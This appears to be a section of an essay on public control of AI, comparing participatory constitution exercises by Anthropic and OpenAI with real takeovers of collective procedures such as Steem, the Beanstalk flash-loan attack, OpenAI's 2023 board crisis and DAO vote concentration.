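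This resembles a supermajority rule and, like other such rules, guarantees consistency only in some cases. Suppose that five statements can't all be true together, and that each participant accepts four of them and rejects one. If the rejections were spread evenly across the statements in both groups, each statement would have 80 percent support in each group, and all five would enter the constitution if the cut-off was 0.64 or lower. Broad principles such as "be honest" and "be kind" rarely contradict each other logically, but they often conflict in a particular conversation. The procedure left those conflicts to training, where the outcome depends partly on which principles the model draws and how it interprets them.

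The organizers merged similar statements and reworded them into principles that a model could use. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

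Anthropic ran the exercise because its own staff had an outsized role in choosing its models' values. It also acknowledged that the organizers had made many subjective decisions. That acknowledgment is useful because participants never voted on most of those decisions, such as the cut-off and the wording.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI considered changing the document, and it adopted some changes and rejected others. It argued that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everybody, but it kept the final decision itself.

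### Who held which power

The two exercises divided power very differently from a court.

| Power | US Supreme Court | Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | OpenAI's exercise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the participants | president and Senate | organizers | OpenAI |
| Choose the questions | justices, from the cases that parties bring | organizers, with additions from participants | OpenAI |
| Choose how to combine answers | each justice, case by case | organizers | OpenAI |
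| Write the final text | justices | organizers | OpenAI |
| Reverse the result | the Court in a later case, among others | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The justices hold most of these powers themselves, which is why the Court can plausibly count as a group agent even when it contradicts itself. It has a record, answers new questions in light of old ones, and can correct its own mistakes. The public had almost none of these powers in either exercise, so the company was the agent and the public supplied it with information. Participants couldn't reconvene to interpret a principle, object to how the company had reworded it, or withdraw it after seeing how the model behaved.

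The information still had some influence. The 2023 participants produced a constitution that differed from the company's, and the resulting model behaved differently. OpenAI changed parts of its document. A company also has a reasonable case for keeping the final say, because it is responsible for what its model does and a sample of 1,000 people may miss a danger that specialists would see. But this kind of influence lasts only as long as a company welcomes it, so it is much weaker than the control that Musk's proposal promises.

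Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that rules of behaviour are only a small part of what a public would have to control. They find decisions for the public at nearly every stage of an AI system's development, including whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, what data it should learn from, who should label the data, what training should reward, and how to trade accuracy against safety, fairness and cost. At present, a small number of people make most of these choices centrally.

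They also draw on earlier research about people who supply data without controlling how developers use it. Somebody who solves a picture puzzle to prove they are human, or writes a review online, may be helping to train an AI without knowing it, and has no say in its design. A brain interface could make this imbalance worse, because it would collect far more information from each user than a survey does, and an operator could describe all of it as public input.

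Each stage that Bachmann and colleagues list would add questions to the public's agenda, and many of these questions are connected. For example, majorities might vote separately for a system to be very safe, very capable and cheap, when developers can deliver only two of the three. The developers would then have to choose which aim to sacrifice, and control would return to them.

Different groups may also deserve different weights at different stages. Patients, for example, have more at stake in a medical system than most people do. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide these weights too, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. That would take an important decision away from the companies, provided that someone else appointed the council, chose its experts and could make the developers obey it.

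## How real collective procedures were taken over

A council that could overrule AI developers would be worth taking over. People have already taken over smaller groups through the groups' own procedures. Two of the best-documented cases come from blockchain projects, where anyone can read the rules and see the votes. A third, less clear-cut case is OpenAI's board, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

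### Steem: voting with customers' tokens

Steem is a blockchain that launched in 2016 to support a social network, Steemit, whose users earned digital tokens for popular posts. The tokens also gave their holders votes to elect "witnesses", who ran the computers that maintained the blockchain and decided which version of its software to use. Each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and the 20 with the most support took the main seats, according to *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020).

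Votes were weighted by tokens, and a holder could give full weight to each of 30 choices. If one side has 60 tokens and the other has 50, each of the first side's 20 candidates gets 60 votes and each of the second side's gets 50, so the first side wins every seat with 55 percent of the tokens. The only protection against short-term voters was that people had to lock their tokens before voting, and unlocking took 13 weeks.

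In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, bought the company behind Steemit. The purchase gave him about 30 percent of all Steem tokens, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organizations. Ten days after the sale became public, the witnesses installed software that kept him from voting with those tokens.

Sun then got votes from exchanges, which are companies where people trade digital currencies. On 2 March, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked more than 42 million tokens and used them to vote for his candidates, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Many of these tokens belonged to customers who had left them on the exchanges for convenience. All 20 elected witnesses lost their seats in less than an hour, according to *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023). The new witnesses then restored the voting rights of Sun's own tokens,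 so he no longer depended entirely on the exchanges. His team also announced that it would cut the unlocking time from 13 weeks to between one and three days, which would remove the main drawback of voting with customers' tokens.

The witnesses had frozen tokens that Sun had paid for, and they had not asked token holders to approve the freeze, so he had some grounds to object. He denied planning a hostile takeover, and CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* quotes his appeal to the "sanctity of private property". But he responded to the freeze by using tokens that other people had paid for.

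Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said that he had approved the change thinking it was a routine upgrade, and that Binance had received no money for it. Huobi also pleaded ignorance, ForkLog reported, and both exchanges promised to withdraw their votes. Users campaigned to win the seats back and held half of them by 8 March, but Sun bought more tokens and regained control.

On 20 March, Sun's opponents left and started a new blockchain, Hive, by copying Steem's software and accounts. They gave most Steem holders matching Hive tokens, but gave none for the stake Sun had bought, or to the people, many of them Korean, who had voted for his witnesses. Within weeks Hive was worth about three times as much as Steem. In May, the witnesses who remained on Steem took tokens worth about $5 million from 65 accounts, including those of some of Hive's founders.

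The exchanges were in much the same position as an interface operator. Their customers had not given them permission to vote, but the software let whoever held the tokens vote. If Zhao's explanation is true, Sun only had to persuade a few managers that the network needed an urgent fix. That makes the comparison more worrying, because it means a custodian can help someone take over a group without wanting to.

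An operator would have advantages that the exchanges lacked. The exchanges' votes were public, so customers noticed them within a day, whereas people might not notice that an operator had altered their signals. The exchanges also had to lock up tokens that their customers might want back, but an operator could cast people's votes without giving anything up.

Leaving would also be harder for a population that lost control of its AI than it was for Steem's users. Those users could copy their blockchain because its software and records were public, and the two networks could then operate independently. The population might be able to copy the AI's software, but not the data centres, and the original AI would still be acting on the same planet.

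### Beanstalk: a majority that lasted for one transaction

Beanstalk was a financial project on the Ethereum blockchain that issued the Bean, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money received votes on changes to the project's software. According to the security firm Halborn, a fast procedure for urgent changes allowed a proposal to take effect after 24 hours if it had two thirds of the votes.

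On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this procedure to empty the project's accounts. The attacker had submitted the necessary proposals in advance and waited out the 24 hours before taking out a flash loan of about $1 billion. Flash loans need no collateral, because the borrower has to repay them within the same blockchain transaction and the software cancels the whole transaction if repayment fails. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received about 80 percent of the votes, passed the proposal, transferred the project's funds and repaid the loan. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) counts more than 20 operations in the transaction, which took 13 seconds according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022).

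The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept between $76 million and $80 million. Two days later a Bean was worth about 6.5 cents. The developers offered the attacker a tenth of the stolen money for returning the rest.

Beanstalk's software lacked a safeguard that would have counted votes by who had held them at an earlier time, as its leaders acknowledged in a summary that The Paypers quotes. If the software had counted votes as they stood when the proposal appeared, the attacker would have needed two thirds of them a day earlier, and a flash loan can't last a day. The 24-hour wait didn't help because it came before the vote. Other members could have studied the proposal during that time, but they had no reason to expect it to pass, and once it passed they had no time to react.

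A security firm had audited Beanstalk's software, but only before the developers added the vulnerable part. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the software worked exactly as they had written it. Checking the code for errors would therefore not have been enough without also asking whether the rule itself was a good one.

When Beanstalk relaunched in August 2022, each member's voting power was fixed at the moment a proposal appeared, and a group of signers had to carry out each decision by hand. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) describes a plan for nine signers, any five of whom could act. The project's founders selected them, and they were anonymous, even to one another. They had to follow the votes, but they could disregard a result if they thought an attacker had compromised it, and they could make emergency repairs or replace a signer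 without any vote. The new procedure would probably have stopped the attack, but it also let a few people whom the members could not identify override everyone else.

The attacker controlled Beanstalk for only seconds, so this was not capture in the sense used here. But a single decision could permanently harm a group that directs AI, even if the usual majority regained control a moment later. For example, the group might release a system that it could not recall.

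### OpenAI: a board that could not enforce its decision

OpenAI's board was a small committee, but it had a task like the one Musk wanted to give humanity: to control advanced AI for everyone's benefit. It ran a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. They gave only vague reasons, according to 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024).

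Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees demanded that the board reinstate Altman and resign, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

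The board had formal authority throughout. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman and had not expected to destabilize the company, though his conduct did not require dismissal (Fortune (2024)). But the employees and Microsoft, which could hire them, had the effective power. If nearly all the employees had left, the board would have kept control of an organization that could no longer develop advanced AI, and the people who could would have been working for a company it did not control.

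According to OpenAI, trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and the new board had full confidence in him. He rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, puts more weight on the fact that the directors, who had come to distrust Altman, could not convince executives and employees that he should go.

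"Capture" doesn't fit these four days well. Altman's supporters won by threatening to leave, not by exploiting the board's voting procedure. Many employees may also have sincerely believed the board was wrong, although someone who agreed with the board still had a reason to sign the letter once nearly everyone else had. The episode did show future directors that they could not easily dismiss a chief executive the staff supported.

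The later restructuring is a better candidate because it concerned the rules themselves. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, objected. In October 2025, the Delaware attorney general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the business, and Microsoft owns about 27 percent.

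OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the Foundation still controls the business and that both have the same mission. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won, including a requirement that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. It calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The journalist Garrison Lovely is more pessimistic in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. He also notes that Microsoft could have blocked the deal but agreed to it in return for new terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

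"Capture" would have been a reasonable word if the first plan had succeeded, because the people the nonprofit was supposed to oversee would have permanently escaped its oversight. The final arrangement keeps the Foundation's formal authority. It will be clear whether that authority is effective only when the Foundation wants something that management, investors and staff all oppose, which is the situation in which the old board lost.

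### How few people hold the votes

Beanstalk was a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, a type of organization whose members vote through software on a blockchain. Founders of DAOs often hoped, like advocates of a linked population, that software would let many people govern without a central authority, but in practice a few people usually decide.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the DAOs required holders to register tokens before voting with them, and on average holders had registered only 21 percent of eligible tokens. A separate analysis of 342 DAOs, cited in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), found that voters who each had more than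 5 percent of the voting power in a decision together accounted for 76.2 percent of it.

Exchanges hold many of the unregistered tokens, and on average they hold more than 10 percent of eligible tokens. Binance alone has enough tokens to decide votes in Lido, which Buterin considers safe because many independent operators run it. Buterin was writing about the operators, but the concentration is among the voters, who can change the operators' rules.

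Part of the concentration comes from a safeguard. Some DAOs make people lock up their tokens for up to four years to vote, so that nobody can buy votes, misuse them and immediately sell them again. Pahari and colleagues found that no DAO in their sample with this rule had been attacked by someone who bought up tokens. But people don't like to lock up their money, so companies offer to do it for them. The company keeps the votes and gives them a substitute token that they can sell at any time and that still earns most of the income.

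| DAO | Company that locks tokens for others | Its share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancer | Aura | 65% |
| Angle | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | Convex | 46% |

Nobody deceived these users. They gave up their votes because they preferred the income and the freedom to sell.

These figures overstate the danger because DAOs give votes in proportion to wealth, whereas Musk's proposal presumably gives each person one vote. Voting power would therefore start out far more equal in a population of augmented humans, but it could still become unequal if people handed their votes to others, as users of Convex did.

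### Buying votes

Buying votes is cheap when each voter thinks their vote won't matter. Suppose a proposal would cost each of 1,000 people $10, and someone offers $1 to anyone who votes for it. Each person is almost certain that their vote won't decide the result, so taking the dollar looks like a gain. The buyer pays $501 for the 501 votes needed to pass the proposal, and the group loses $10,000.

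*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar purchase at Compound, a lending project, in July 2024, except that the attackers bought tokens instead of paying voters. They acquired more than 680,000 tokens, about twice as many as other members suspected. Their first two proposals failed, but fewer people voted against each new one. The third passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with 82 percent of the votes in favour arriving in the last 34 minutes. Nobody at Compound had the power to veto it, and the project gave someone that power afterwards.

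An earlier survey found ten attacks in which someone bought or borrowed enough tokens to try to take over a DAO. Five failed, each because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At the DAO Venus, the proposal's author promised supporters $29 million in tokens, and most of the votes cast were in favour, but a veto stopped the proposal. Vetoes therefore work fairly well, but a veto holder owns part of the combining step, which the single-agent version rules out.

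Augmentation would make some of these takeovers harder. If each living person had one non-transferable vote, nobody could borrow a billion dollars' worth of votes for 13 seconds. Effortless voting would also raise turnout. At Uniswap, another DAO, more people take part in the free preliminary polls than in the binding votes, which carry a fee. If Compound's members could have responded within seconds, they might have defeated the third proposal, unless the attackers had waited until the last second.

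But people can sell how they vote even if they can't sell the vote itself. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that votes can be bought this way in any system where people create their own voting keys on devices that nobody else can check, and that the same methods can be used to coerce voters. An implant's record of its user's choices would give a buyer convincing proof of how that person voted.

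### Voting for other people

The exchanges on Steem voted on behalf of people who had not asked them to. In most DAOs, members can also choose a delegate to vote for them, which makes sense if they have no time to study every proposal. But the websites where people choose delegates offer little help in finding one who shares their views. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) observes that these sites mostly let users sort delegates by their current voting power. This probably helps the most powerful delegates gain more.

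In a linked population, the delegates would probably be people's own AI assistants. If most of those assistants came from one company, it could vote on behalf of billions of customers, as Binance voted with millions of its customers' tokens on Steem. An attacker might not need to control the assistants for long, because an update that changed how they voted for one minute would give the attacker a temporary majority, as a flash loan can.

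A good interface could also protect people by showing them every vote cast in their name and letting them cancel it. When Binance registered to vote on Uniswap in 2022, public protest made it withdraw, and it called the registration a mistake. Protests like this depend on people finding out in time. An implant could alert them immediately, unless its operator was the one misusing their votes.

### Changing the rule

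A temporary majority can become permanent by changing the rules. Sun needed the exchanges' votes only until his own tokens could vote again. The previous witnesses had done something similar when they took votes away from Sun, who might have replaced them.

Time to react can stop this, and so can someone outside the group with the power to object. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, 24 DAOs carry out votes automatically, and nine of them do so as soon as a proposal passes. The others wait one to three days, which lets people who dislike a decision withdraw their money first. A linked population could likewise count votes as they stood a week earlier and wait another week before acting. But it would then give up much of the speed that was supposed to let humans keep pace with AI, and people who disliked a decision about AI would have nowhere to withdraw to.

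OpenAI's first restructuring plan failed because two state governments could object to it. A population that included all of humanity would have nobody outside it to object. It could set up a separate court to protect its rules, but the judges would use the same implants and assistants as everyone else.

### Making everyone depend on one party

The exchanges' customers, Convex's users and OpenAI's board all kept what looked like ownership or authority, but they had no practical way to do without the party they depended on. The exchanges held their customers' tokens, Convex offered an income that people wanted, and OpenAI's employees had skills the board could not replace.

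Augmentation would probably make this kind of takeover easier than any other. An implant needs maintenance and software updates, and a person who has come to think with an AI's help might find life without it very hard. An operator could then win votes by telling people which result would let it continue the service, without buying, casting or altering any votes. The engineers who ran the system could do the same by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

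Several competing operators that followed a common technical standard would give people an alternative, but switching would have to be easy. A Steem user who distrusted an exchange could move tokens to a private account, while someone who distrusted the maker of their implant might need surgery. Even with a choice of companies, people may gather around the most convenient one, as happened with more than half of Curve's voting power.
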